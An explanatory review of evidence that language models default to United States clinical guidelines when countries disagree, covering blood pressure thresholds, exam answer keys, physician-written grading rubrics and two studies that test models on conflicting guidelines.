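# American guideline defaults in language models' medical answers, exam benchmarks and grading rubrics

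## National guidelines, exam answer keys and grading rubrics

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer medical questions for patients and clinicians in many countries. Clinical guidelines are recommendations that medical societies or public bodies publish on how to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. Two countries' guidelines sometimes recommend different actions for the same patient, so the right answer can depend on the country. The American default is a model's tendency to follow United States guidelines in such cases when the user has not asked for them. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, reported this tendency for imaging of the brain and spine. Researchers disagree about how far it extends, what causes it and whether newer training methods reduce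 or worsen it.

### Who writes guidelines, and why they differ

In the United States, medical societies write most of the guidelines relevant here. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) issue the blood pressure guideline with eleven other organisations. Professional societies also write guidelines in Europe and Japan, including the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) and the Japanese Society of Hypertension (JSH). In England, a public body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), writes guidelines and weighs cost alongside clinical benefit. In each case, a committee gathers the published studies, judges their quality and agrees on recommendations.

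Guidelines are not laws, and NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) opens with a notice that clinicians need not apply its recommendations and remain responsible for fitting their decisions to the patient. The local standard can still matter in court. Bazerbachi and colleagues point out that a malpractice case in France depends on what a reasonable clinician working there would have done.

Committees that read the same trials tend to diverge when they turn the evidence into recommendations. A trial can estimate how much a drug lowers the risk of stroke, but committees must judge how much risk justifies lifelong treatment and whether clinics have the equipment a recommendation requires. NICE, for example, recommends confirming most diagnoses of hypertension with a portable monitor that records blood pressure through the day. This was the most cost-effective method in its economic model, and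 the committee expected the savings from avoided over-diagnosis to outweigh the initial expense. It also acknowledged that some areas had no access to the monitors. A health system with fewer monitors, or a different price for them, could reasonably choose another method.

Drug approval is also national. In 2019, NICE suggested spironolactone for high blood pressure that three other drugs had not controlled, although this use was off-label (outside the terms of the drug's licence) for some preparations in Britain. Bazerbachi and colleagues list the trade-offs in imaging guidelines as radiation, cost, diagnostic yield and time to treatment.

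A screening test raises more false alarms for each case it finds where the disease is rarer. For example, a hypothetical test might detect 90% of cases and wrongly flag 5% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people in a country where 1% have the disease, it would find 90 of the 100 cases and raise 495 false alarms, between five and six for each case found. In a country where 0.1% have the disease, it would find 9 of the 10 cases and raise about 500 false alarms, some 55 for each case found. Committees in the two countries could therefore agree on the evidence, yet one could recommend the test and the other reject it.

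### One blood pressure reading under four guidelines

Suppose a 50-year-old with no other illness has a clinic blood pressure of 134/84 mmHg. The first number is the systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and the second is the diastolic pressure, between beats.

In the United States this person has stage 1 hypertension, which the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) defines as 130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic. Either number would be enough for the diagnosis. In Europe the same person has "elevated blood pressure", a category that the European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC clinical practice guidelines* introduced for readings of 120–139 or 70–89. Hypertension there still starts at 140/90. NICE also uses 140/90 in the clinic, and asks for an average of at least 135/85 outside it before a doctor confirms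 the diagnosis. Japan's threshold is also 140/90, according to a Joetsu City health leaflet that summarizes the 2025 JSH guideline. Readings of 130–139 or 80–89 are classed there as *kōchi ketsuatsu*, roughly "high-value blood pressure", a category below hypertension.

| Guideline | Edition | Hypertension starts at (clinic reading) | What 134/84 counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA | August 2025 | 130/80 | Stage 1 hypertension |
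| ESC | August 2024 | 140/90 | Elevated blood pressure |
| NICE | August 2019, latest change February 2026 | 140/90, with 135/85 outside the clinic | Not hypertension |
| JSH | August 2025 | 140/90 | *Kōchi ketsuatsu*, below hypertension |

The label affects treatment. According to the Preventive Cardiovascular Nurses Association's *Putting updated blood pressure guidelines into practice*, American patients whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is under 7.5% should have three to six months of changes in diet and exercise, then a drug if their average blood pressure is still 130/80 or higher. The ESC reserves drugs in this blood pressure range for people at high risk, and *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* puts its cut-off at a ten-year risk of 10%. NICE recommends measuring blood pressure again at least every five years. Since February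 2026, according to NICE's *Update information*, it has also recommended healthy-living advice for people whose blood pressure is raised but who do not have hypertension. So if a low-risk patient's blood pressure stays at 134/84 for six months, an American clinic could prescribe a drug, while an English clinic could give healthy-living advice instead.

According to a European Renal Association commentary on the 2025 American blood pressure guideline, the American and European guidelines mostly agree on who should receive drugs and on a target below 130/80 for most patients. They differ in what they call a systolic pressure of 130–139, in how they treat people at lower risk, and in whether to aim below 120 systolic. A question about treating a high-risk patient might therefore have the same correct answer under both guidelines, but a question about the name of the condition would not.

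The committees largely agree that risk rises steadily with blood pressure and that no reading marks the point where it begins to matter. According to *A European Renal Association (ERA) synopsis for nephrology practice*, the 2023 guideline from the European Society of Hypertension, a separate body from the ESC, acknowledges that 140/90 is an arbitrary threshold and that the risk of death from stroke or heart disease rises from about 115/75. The society keeps the threshold because trials show that treatment above it does more good than inaction.

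Japan left its threshold unchanged for even more practical reasons. In a Radio Nikkei talk on the guideline, the speaker cites Japanese data in which people with blood pressure of 130–140 over 80–90 have about twice as much stroke and heart disease as people at around 120/80, and insists that doctors must not leave this group alone. But the speaker explains that moving the threshold would have disrupted health check-ups and insured care, and that the guideline's makers wanted a social consensus first.

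The United States used a threshold of 140/90 until 2017, according to NEJM Clinician. NICE considered the evidence behind the American change when it prepared its 2019 guideline. Nursing in Practice reported at the time that the change had put an additional 14% of the US population into the high blood pressure category, and that NICE's draft found the evidence for lower thresholds "difficult to interpret". The final NICE guideline gives a narrower reason for keeping its threshold, that no evidence showed a different one would make clinic readings agree better with day-long monitoring. The two committees were to some extent answering different questions, since NICE's reason concerns measurement, while Daniel Jones, the chair of the American committee, spoke about addressing people's risks earlier.

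*Trends in the hypertension care cascade under dual guideline criteria in Peru* classifies participants in ten years of national surveys under both the European Society of Hypertension's categories and the American ones.

Which guidelines agree with each other depends on the topic. For people aged 80 and over who already take blood pressure drugs, NICE sets a clinic target below 150/90. *Ikigai in aging hearts*, a review of heart care for older people in Japan, reports that the European, Japanese and American guidelines all aim below 130/80 in older adults, though the European one adds "if tolerated". A treated 82-year-old at 144/82 would therefore meet the target in England but be above the other three. An answer of "below 130/80" would match the Japanese guideline as well as the American one.

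Countries differ on the first scan for suspected stroke. American protocols start with computed tomography (CT), a fast X-ray scan that rules out bleeding so that doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. French and Korean pathways put more emphasis on early magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows more about the cause and likely outcome. Bazerbachi and colleagues, who draw this contrast, add that each choice is tied to emergency transport, staffing and equipment. A hospital whose stroke service is organized around one type of scan therefore cannot switch to the other on a chatbot's advice.

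### How a national standard gets into a model

A language model acquires most of its medical knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a large body of text. If that text pairs "hypertension" with 130/80 more often than with 140/90, the model is more likely to give the American figure when a question names no country. Developers keep their training text confidential, so the evidence on its make-up is indirect. Bazerbachi and colleagues cite a figure of 93% for the share of English in an earlier GPT model's training text. They also cite an analysis of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which American research supplied 30.6% of the references and no other country reached 15%, even in its own national guideline. These figures are suggestive, but neither directly measures how often American recommendations appear in training text, because NICE and the ESC also publish in English, and a guideline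 can cite American trials while recommending something that no American society would.

Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a person or program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Either the person or the program can introduce a national standard through the reward. Bazerbachi and colleagues argue that many human raters judge answers from an American regulatory perspective, but their evidence is a magazine article on the rating industry, not a survey of medical raters.

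American guideline defaults can also enter through exams. An answer key lists the options that a multiple-choice exam or benchmark counts as correct. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions on which developers compare models. Much medical testing of language models has relied on questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the country's exam series for a medical licence. The best-known collection is MedQA, which draws on licensing exams from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. A question might describe a patient with a blood pressure of 134/84 and offer the options "normal", "elevated blood pressure", "stage 1 hypertension" and "stage 2 hypertension". A key that follows the 2025 American guideline would accept only "stage 1 hypertension", so a model that picked "elevated blood pressure", as a cardiologist in Madrid might, would be marked wrong.

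The lost mark affects a model's development only when a developer uses exam scores to choose between two versions, or trains the model on exam questions and rewards answers that match the key.

An open-ended question has no options to tick, so the answer is scored against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. Each criterion adds points if the answer does something desirable or subtracts them if it does something harmful. A second language model, the grader, checks the answer against each criterion. HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses this method with rubrics written by physicians.

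Here is an invented rubric for grading two answers to a user who writes, "My blood pressure was 134/84 at the clinic. Is that high?" One answer follows the American guideline and the other follows NICE. Both are careful, and neither recommends anything dangerous.

| Criterion | Points | American-style answer | British-style answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the reading is stage 1 hypertension | +5 | 5 | 0 |
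| Suggests repeat measurements at home | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advises less salt and more exercise | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tells the user to start a drug without seeing a clinician | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of a possible 10 | | 10 | 5 |

The grader checked each line correctly. The national standard came from the wording of the top criterion. If the physician had written "states that the reading is below the British threshold for hypertension", the totals would have been swapped.

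Rubric training is reinforcement learning in which the rubric score is the reward. One common form samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the average. If an American-style answer scores 10 and a British-style answer scores 5, the average is 7.5, so the update makes the American-style answer more probable and the British-style answer less so. Over thousands of questions, criteria that consistently favor one country's style could make the model more likely to answer in that style.

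### Three kinds of error

When a model's advice fails a local check, the failure can be of quite different kinds, and a single accuracy figure hides which.

Some answers are wrong under any country's guidelines. NICE recommends that a specialist see a patient the same day if their blood pressure is 180/120 or higher and they have chest pain or new confusion. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* recommends outpatient treatment for readings above 180/120 only if there is no sign of acute organ damage. A chatbot that tells a patient with such a reading and chest pain or new confusion to book an appointment next month fails both standards. In tests by Bazerbachi and colleagues, DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also gave a wrong answer when it proposed a "PERRIA scintigraphy" to confirm brain death. They count the name among the models' invented or mistaken answers.

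Other answers are right in only one country. For example, telling a patient with a blood pressure of 134/84 that they have stage 1 hypertension is correct in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Guidelines conflict only in errors of this kind, so only these errors can show which country's guideline a model follows.

Other answers are clinically sound but get local details wrong. An answer may rightly tell a patient in Japan to call an ambulance for crushing chest pain, but give the number as 911 instead of 119. A British reader may not recognise "acetaminophen" as paracetamol. Likewise, NICE's recommendations refer to National Health Service web pages and a British scheme for home blood pressure monitoring, which are of little use to a patient in Ohio. These mistakes may be easier to fix than conflicts between guidelines because the clinical reasoning can stay the same, but they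 can still do harm, especially when the emergency number is wrong.

To show that a model defaults to American guidelines, a researcher needs a case in which the American and local guidelines conflict, and must then check that the answer agrees with the American one. A mismatch with the local guideline is not enough, because the answer may match a third guideline instead. For example, if a model tells a patient in Leeds that 134/84 is "elevated blood pressure", the answer matches the ESC's categories but neither NICE's nor the American ones. In the American categories, "elevated" means 120–129 systolic with a diastolic pressure below 80.

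Old editions of the guidelines complicate that check. If a model's answer to an American patient is that 134/84 is not hypertension, the answer may come from British advice or from American advice that predates 2017. "Prehypertension", an earlier term for 120–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic, matches none of the four current guidelines, but it is American in origin, as is "stage 1 hypertension".

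## The main views on the American default

Researchers and developers disagree about whether the American default is a bias, a sign that the model lacks a fact about the patient, or a reasonable starting point. They also disagree about whether physician-written rubrics will correct it or spread it. Some of these positions concern the cause and others the harm or the remedy, so a person can hold several at once.

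### A bias learned from training text

Bazerbachi and colleagues call the default a geographic bias, which they define as a systematic preference for one country's guidelines over equally valid alternatives. They contrast it with the racial and gender bias that other researchers have found in medical models. A racially biased model gives some patients worse advice than others, while a geographically biased one applies a foreign standard of care to a whole population.

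They think the main cause is "almost certainly" the imbalance in the training text, which human raters then amplify. They think European privacy law adds to the imbalance by making it harder to release medical records from European hospitals, while the United States and China supply most of the open collections of clinical text. They also found the preference in models from French and Chinese companies, and take this as a sign that it comes from text all developers share rather than from the choices of American engineers. That reasoning is plausible but indirect, since they didn't retrain a model on a different mix of text to see whether the preference went away.

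To remove a bias with this origin, developers could balance the training text by region and recruit raters from more countries, but Bazerbachi and colleagues expect the cost of hiring medical experts in each region to be prohibitive. They prefer to give the trained model the text of the local guideline along with the question. They suggest that a country or hospital might eventually need its own system, with the national guidelines in a separate layer on top of a general model.

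### Missing information about the patient

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) argues that because messages listing symptoms seldom give a location, the model infers a country from the language of the message and applies that country's norms. A message in Japanese gets advice suited to Japan, where patients usually go to a clinic first, while one in English gets advice suited to the United States, where people are more readily sent to the emergency room. Wong attributes this readiness to defensive medicine, the practice of ordering extra care to avoid being sued.

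On this account, the model has learned the norms of several countries and infers from a user's language which to apply, rather than having a fixed preference for American care. It applies the wrong norms when the user's language and location do not match, as in Wong's examples of a Hindi-speaking immigrant in San Francisco and an English speaker living in Tokyo. The inference is correct for a Japanese speaker in Tokyo, and Wong would not want developers to remove the model's knowledge of local practice.

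The remedy takes little effort. A developer can state the patient's country in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. If the developer doesn't know the country, the model can ask the user.

Wong's evidence comes from one model and one set of symptoms, and it concerns triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where to send them. A model could have learned that Japanese patients go to clinics first without having learned what the Japanese Society of Hypertension recommends for a reading of 134/84. Including the word "Japan" in the prompt would then not be enough to get the Japanese recommendation.

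### American guidance as an acceptable starting point

An American default would do less harm where clinicians already use American guidelines. Cancer care is the clearest case. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centers, publishes guidelines for most types of cancer. According to NCCN's *Global Program*, nearly half of the guidelines' more than 1.8 million registered users report living outside the United States.

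Many of these users have no local alternative. Bazarbachi and Zelenetz (2014), in *International Adaptation and Use of NCCN Guidelines*, note that many countries have no national or regional guidelines, and describe a project that began adapting NCCN guidelines for the Middle East and North Africa in 2008. (Ali Bazarbachi and Naël Bazerbachi, of the neuroradiology study, are different people.) *Adapting clinical guidelines in India* gives the usual explanation, that writing guidelines takes money and technical skill that poorer countries often lack. Egypt has no national body that develops or approves guidelines, according to *Adapting global evidence-based practice guidelines to the Egyptian healthcare context*, so a committee of pediatricians adapts global ones. *To adopt, to adapt, or to contextualise* argues that a country needs a reason to write a new guideline, because good ones for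 many conditions are already free online.

Some researchers who test language models rely on this position without arguing for it. In *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, a study from a hospital in a "resource-limited setting", reviewers judged the models' advice against NCCN guidelines, and against European ones for tumors that depend on a particular mutated gene. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models*, a nationwide study of liver cancer, used prompts that told the models to follow the American and European liver societies' guidelines. An answer that follows the American guideline can count as correct in both studies, but Bazerbachi and colleagues might count it as a sign of bias if a local guideline disagreed.

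The argument supports borrowing a guideline, but not necessarily an American one. *Pan-Asian adapted ESMO Clinical Practice Guidelines for the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up* reports that Asian experts adopted the European Society for Medical Oncology's recommendations on endometrial cancer after rewording nine of them. *Newborn and child health national and provincial clinical practice guidelines*, a review covering South Africa, Nigeria and Malawi, suggests World Health Organization guidance as a good option where resources are short. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* uses the European society's guidelines rather than NCCN's as its formal standard, to stay in line with European practice.

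Most of these authors also want the borrowed text adapted before use. NCCN itself publishes regional versions that account for local resources, population differences in metabolism and which drugs regulators have approved. The need is greatest in poorer countries. *Development, implementation and validation of resource-stratified guidelines in low-income and middle-income countries* reports that 85% of the trials registered between 2005 and 2013 planned to recruit in high-income countries, and warns that many treatments proven there are ineffective elsewhere. *Recommendations for the treatment of endometrial cancer in settings with limited resources*, written by a panel of specialists from 13 countries, calls precise adherence to international guidelines a "challenging and complex task" for poorer health systems.

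Defenders of borrowing American guidelines write about clinicians, and their case is weaker for chatbots. An oncologist in Cairo who reads an NCCN guideline knows that it is American and can tell when the hospital lacks a recommended drug. A patient who asks a chatbot may not know that the answer follows an American guideline or that the local hospital lacks the drug. The argument is also weak in England, France and Japan, which have their own guidelines.

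### Rubrics from many countries as a correction

For HealthBench, OpenAI asked 262 physicians from 60 countries to define a good answer. An outside researcher called the breadth of the group "amazing" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and its examples include global health and "context seeking" (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

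OpenAI also presents adapting health answers to a user's location as a goal. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model could tailor them to a user's context, knowledge level and location, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI releases new model with health focus*. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists "not tailoring to local healthcare context" among the failures that physicians look for. By then its physicians worked in 49 languages and had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and OpenAI turned their feedback into rubrics for measuring later models.

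The strongest argument for rubrics is that they can score things an exam key cannot. For a question about a blood pressure of 134/84, a physician can award points for asking where the user lives or explaining that the threshold differs between countries, and subtract points for giving an emergency number that does not work in the user's country. With enough such criteria from enough countries, a model would score best by following the standard of each user's country.

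This would change the model's behavior only if the rubrics, or the judgments behind them, were used to train it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its January announcement of products for hospitals that physicians' feedback "has directly informed model training", and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions "dedicated training" for health conversations. The company does not say in any of these announcements that it uses HealthBench's rubrics as training rewards. The total of 60 countries also doesn't show how many criteria physicians from each country wrote, or whether they wrote them with local patients in mind.

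### Rubrics as carriers of foreign assumptions

In *Beyond the Rubric*, S. Dey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge HealthBench's global network of physicians but still find the benchmark "grounded in Western guidelines and assumptions". They work with Myna Bolo, a chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. They argue that a criterion suited to one country can penalize an answer that is right in another. For example, a question about breastfeeding in public names no country, but the criterion requires American law. They also object that many criteria reflect how clinicians talk, while the women they serve prefer a short answer with clear next steps.

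Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from Japan in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*. Most of HealthBench's conversations make sense in Japan because people everywhere ask about diabetes or travel vaccines, but the standard for a safe and complete answer depends much more on local guidelines, law and custom. Translating the benchmark leaves the foreign standard in place, so they call for a "J-HealthBench" with criteria rewritten for Japan.

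Both papers are about grading. The fear that rubrics would spread foreign assumptions depends on how training with them affects models, which neither group tested. "Western" is also broader than "American", so a criterion could assume a European or North American patient without preferring the American blood pressure threshold to the British one.

### Which views are compatible

Wong's conclusions differ from those of Bazerbachi and colleagues, but both think that models learn national practices from training text. An imbalance in that text could produce an American default that a stated location then overrides. Both would also remedy this by adding context. Wong would add a sentence naming the country, while Bazerbachi and colleagues would add the whole local guideline, which makes sense if the model has learned too little about that guideline to follow it by name.

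One can also consider the default a bias but tolerate it in some places. Bazerbachi and colleagues concede that advice with an American slant might in theory serve a patient better than no guideline, or even than strict adherence to a local one. They cite early evidence from Penda Health in Kenya, where language model support appeared to reduce diagnostic errors even when it did not strictly follow local guidelines. Whether the default does harm then depends on the alternative. It is a mistake in a French hospital with a stroke service organized around MRI, but may be the best advice available in a country with no cancer guideline.

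OpenAI's critics still see value in its method. Dey and colleagues would keep HealthBench as a "backbone" and add dated checks for each region that give credit to locally valid answers, and Hisada and colleagues call it an "invaluable foundation". Wong's proposal is also compatible with the method, because a criterion can reward a model for asking where the patient is. Bazerbachi and colleagues are more doubtful about human feedback in general, which they say cannot resolve conflicts between guidelines if the evaluators themselves apply American standards. OpenAI's network partly addresses their concern about the cost of recruiting local experts, but it does not show which standards those experts apply.

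### The factual questions that divide them

Some of the remaining disagreement is about values, such as how much a health system should give up for consistency with its own guidelines. Most of it turns on five questions that researchers can test:

- What do models do when guidelines conflict? Consistent agreement with the American guideline would support the charge of bias, while errors scattered among several countries' guidelines would point to weak medical knowledge.

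- Is context enough? Wong's account implies that stating the country should bring the advice into line with local practice, and that a change of language should often do the same. If models know too little about other countries' guidelines, they will need the text itself.

- Do exams reward American answers? A high score on USMLE questions could reflect medicine that is the same everywhere. The answer depends on how many questions would have a different correct option under another country's guidelines.

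- What do rubrics contain? OpenAI's position is stronger if most criteria hold across countries or ask for local adaptation, and its critics' position is stronger if many demand one country's drugs, laws or thresholds where the user has named no country.

- What does training on rubrics do? A direct test would compare the same model before and after rubric training on cases where guidelines conflict. A higher HealthBench score alone would not settle the matter, because a model could earn it by adapting better to each country or by learning whatever foreign assumptions the criteria contain.

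## Which guideline models follow when countries disagree

Two studies have tested language models on cases where American guidance conflicts with guidance from elsewhere. Bazerbachi and colleagues wrote 30 cases about imaging of the brain and spine. When the prompt named no guideline, three general-purpose models each followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 731 pairs of cases and named the country in every prompt. The models still scored an average of 11.1 percentage points lower on the non-American versions of the cases.

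### When the prompt names no guideline

Two members of the French team, with one and five years' experience in neuroradiology, looked through hospital cases in Lille for situations in which American and non-American societies gave conflicting advice. They counted a conflict if the guidelines differed on whether to scan, which type of scan to use, when to do it or which technical settings to choose. They included only guidelines in English or French, 30 in total, from 18 societies in the United States, France, Britain, Canada and Europe as a whole. They then wrote 30 fictitious patient cases, and in each one the American guideline and one other called for different imaging.

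Bazerbachi's medical thesis, *Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage* (2026), gives examples of such conflicts besides the choice between CT and MRI for a suspected stroke. In one, French law requires a test to confirm brain death even when doctors have already established it at the bedside, while doctors in the United States need the test only if the bedside examination cannot settle the question. For this test, France uses CT angiography or a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and the United States uses conventional angiography, Doppler ultrasound or a radioactive tracer scan.

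Other conflicts are milder. For patients with multiple sclerosis, a French body recommends that every follow-up brain MRI include a diffusion sequence, a type of image the scanner can take. Guidance that Bazerbachi classes as American makes the sequence optional. Such a conflict is hard to score because an answer that includes the sequence is consistent with both guidelines.

Bazerbachi and colleagues gave the cases to OpenAI's GPT-o3, the French company Mistral AI's Mistral Large and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in March and April 2025. They repeated the test a day later and also ran it in French. The two doctors who had chosen the cases judged each answer independently, counting it as adherent to a guideline if the imaging it recommended matched that guideline. If an answer proposed a wrong or non-existent test, they counted it as following neither guideline. The two agreed on 93%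 of their ratings and settled the rest by discussion.

In English, all three models chose the American guideline in 27 of 30 cases, compared with about 15 expected from random choice. The repeat run gave consistent results. In French, GPT-o3 chose it 26 times, DeepSeek 25 and Mistral 24. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the English result runs from 74% to 97%. This rules out an even split, but the sample is too small to rank the models or to show which kinds of conflict cause the most trouble.

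The team later added MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. In English, it followed the American guideline in 19 cases, the other guideline in none and neither in 11. In French, the split was 18 American, 2 non-American and 10 neither. When MedGemma followed a guideline, it was almost always the American one, but about a third of its answers were wrong. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that its small size may explain the errors, since it has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1.

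The 90% figure applies only to cases the team chose because the guidelines conflict. Suppose one imaging question in ten involved such a conflict. A model that followed the American guideline in 90% of those would contradict the local guideline on about 9 of every 100 questions. The true frequency of conflicts is unknown. The team acknowledges that neuroradiology has an unusually large and sometimes contradictory set of guidelines, so the effect could be smaller in specialties where countries agree more. The three main models are about eighteen months old, and the exact numbers may not hold for their successors.

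Some of the American answers may also come from a general tendency to recommend CT. CT is the American choice for a suspected stroke, and it is also the faster and more widely available scan. A model that recommends CT in most emergencies would therefore appear to follow American guidance on stroke, whatever it had learned about either country. Ruling this out would require a set of cases in which the American guideline recommended CT about as often as the other guideline did. The main results do not break the answers down by which guideline recommended CT.

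### When the prompt names a guideline

Bazerbachi and colleagues next added an instruction to use a particular guideline, such as the New Orleans Head CT Criteria. They asked about each case twice, once with the American guideline and once with the competing one, which gave 60 answers per model. They then repeated the test with web search on, and again with the guideline attached as a PDF. The table shows how many answers, out of 30, matched the guideline named in the prompt.

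| Help given to the model | Guideline requested | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | American | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Name only | Other | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Name and web search | American | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Name and web search | Other | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Name and full text | American | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| Name and full text | Other | 27 | 24 | 26 |

When the user requested a guideline only by name, the models followed it in 77% to 87% of answers if it was American and 30% to 37% if it was French or British. Naming a French or British guideline still had some effect, since at most 3 of a model's 30 answers in English could have matched it without the name, compared with 9 to 11 with the name.

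The results don't show how many of the failed answers gave the American recommendation, so these failures can't all be counted as evidence of an American default.

Naming the American guideline did not help either. GPT-o3 matched American advice in 27 cases when the prompt mentioned no guideline, but in 23 when it asked for the American one by name. Mistral fell from 27 to 24 and DeepSeek from 27 to 26. Differences this small could be chance. They could also arise if the models had learned what American doctors usually do but not which society recommends what. The models would then have difficulty following even an American guideline by name, and more difficulty with one that appears less often in the training text.

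MedGemma performed worst with named guidelines. In English, it gave the correct answer for 15 of the 30 American guidelines and 1 of the 30 others. In French, it gave the correct answer for 16 of the American guidelines and 5 of the others.

A patient is unlikely to name a guideline, though, and a developer may know only which country the user is in. Bazerbachi and colleagues did not test a prompt that gave only the country.

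### When the prompt names a country

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested this using *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians with a long entry, called a monograph, on each condition. The American edition focuses on United States guidelines and practice. The International edition draws on guidelines from Britain, the rest of Europe, Oceania and elsewhere, as well as American ones. They selected 82 conditions for which the two editions give different recommendations.

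Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's own models, turned these differences into test cases. It first compared the two editions and listed differences that would change what a clinician did, such as a different first-choice drug or treatment threshold. It was instructed to ignore differences in wording, spelling and measurement units, as well as different names for the same drug, such as acetaminophen and paracetamol. For each difference it listed, it had to copy out the relevant passage from both editions.

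The model then checked each proposed difference against both full monographs. The team kept a difference only if the check found that it was real, would change the clinical decision, and merited a confidence score of at least 4 out of 5. Gemini then wrote patient cases for which the two editions would recommend different care. Each case had two versions, one set in the United States and one in another country such as the United Kingdom, each with its own reference answer.

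One pair concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, according to the British calculator QRISK3. The American edition recommends a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The International edition follows NICE and recommends routinely offering one only when the ten-year risk is 10% or more. The correct plan for her is therefore to start the drug in the United States and hold off in the United Kingdom.

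Seven Gemini models, including 3.8 Flash, wrote a diagnosis and a management plan for every version, five times each. The prompt gave the place and country of practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash also graded each plan on a four-point scale.

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent / acceptable | Matches the recommendation, or is an equally appropriate alternative |
| 3 | Minor deviation | Not ideal but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
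| 2 | Moderate deviation | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| 1 | Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign |

Adherence in this study is the share of plans that scored 4. For the paired cases, the grader also received a description of the difference between the editions and a checklist based on it, so that the score would depend on the regional recommendation. The published regional results do not separate plans that scored 3 from those that scored 1, so readers cannot tell from them how dangerous the errors were.

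All seven models scored higher for adherence on the American versions, by an average of 11.1 points. Other averages in the paper imply that the models gave acceptable plans for about 69% of the American cases and 58% of the International ones.

The gap was between 40 and 57 points when Bazerbachi and colleagues named a guideline. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Gemini models were newer, their cases came from many specialties, and their prompts named a country instead of a document. Still, the smaller gap with the Gemini models makes it risky to generalize from Bazerbachi and colleagues' 30 imaging cases to all medical advice.

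Both versions of a case describe essentially the same patient, so weak medical knowledge alone should lower both scores by similar amounts. The lower International score therefore suggests a region-specific problem. However, the models may have been unfamiliar with the international recommendations and made various errors, rather than defaulting to American guidelines.

Bergamaschi and colleagues' reading of the answers supports the American explanation. In International cases, the models sometimes adopted local vocabulary while applying "more US-typical diagnostic or treatment criteria". They might mention NHS pathways, an ambulance transfer through 999 or Hartmann's solution, an intravenous fluid that American doctors know by another name. A British patient could easily take those words as a sign that the medical advice was British too. After an experiment on triage, Wong proposed stating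 the patient's country as a remedy, but these answers show that doing so can change the wording without changing the treatment. The team doesn't report how many answers fit this pattern, so it's unclear how much of the 11-point gap the pattern explains.

A general tendency to recommend too much care could explain some of the models' agreement with American guidelines. In the diabetes case, the American edition recommends a drug and the International edition withholds it. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models recommended more tests and referrals than the doctors who treated the patients. If American guidelines more often call for action, a model with this tendency would agree with them more often even if it did not default to American guidance. The paper does not report how many of the 731 differences had the American guidance calling for more action and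 how many had it calling for less.

A more serious problem is that Gemini 3.8 Flash found the differences, wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers. If it misread the International edition more often than the American one, it would have marked some correct International plans as wrong and exaggerated the gap. But if the grader favoured American practice, it might have wrongly accepted a statin for the British patient, making the gap look smaller than it is. The authors acknowledge that using Gemini throughout could introduce bias.

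The team compared the grader with physicians on only 200 cases, all from the American edition. Its score exactly matched the physician's in 178 of them, or 89%. But a grader that gave every plan a 4 would have matched 79% of the time, because the physicians rated 158 of the plans as adherent. The physicians also saw an earlier version of the grader's score before giving their own, and the team adjusted the grader on the same 200 cases. No physicians separately validated the regional grades, which the team says is still needed. Outsiders cannot easily do this either, because BMJ's license currently prevents the team from releasing the cases.

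The International edition is also an imperfect substitute for any one country's standard. If it adopts an American recommendation that NICE rejects, the two editions agree, and the pipeline misses a conflict that a British doctor would see. If it follows a European society instead of NICE, a model could lose marks for giving a British patient NICE's advice. Both editions come from one publisher and mainly reflect care in rich countries, a limitation noted in the paper. Only the Flash and Flash Lite versions of Gemini were tested, so the results may not hold for larger models or those of other companies.

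### Web search and supplied guidelines

Results in both studies improved when the models had access to information beyond their training data. In the imaging study, web search raised scores on non-American guidelines from 11 to 24 out of 30 for GPT-o3, from 9 to 19 for Mistral and from 9 to 15 for DeepSeek. Attaching the guideline itself worked better still, with scores between 24 and 27.

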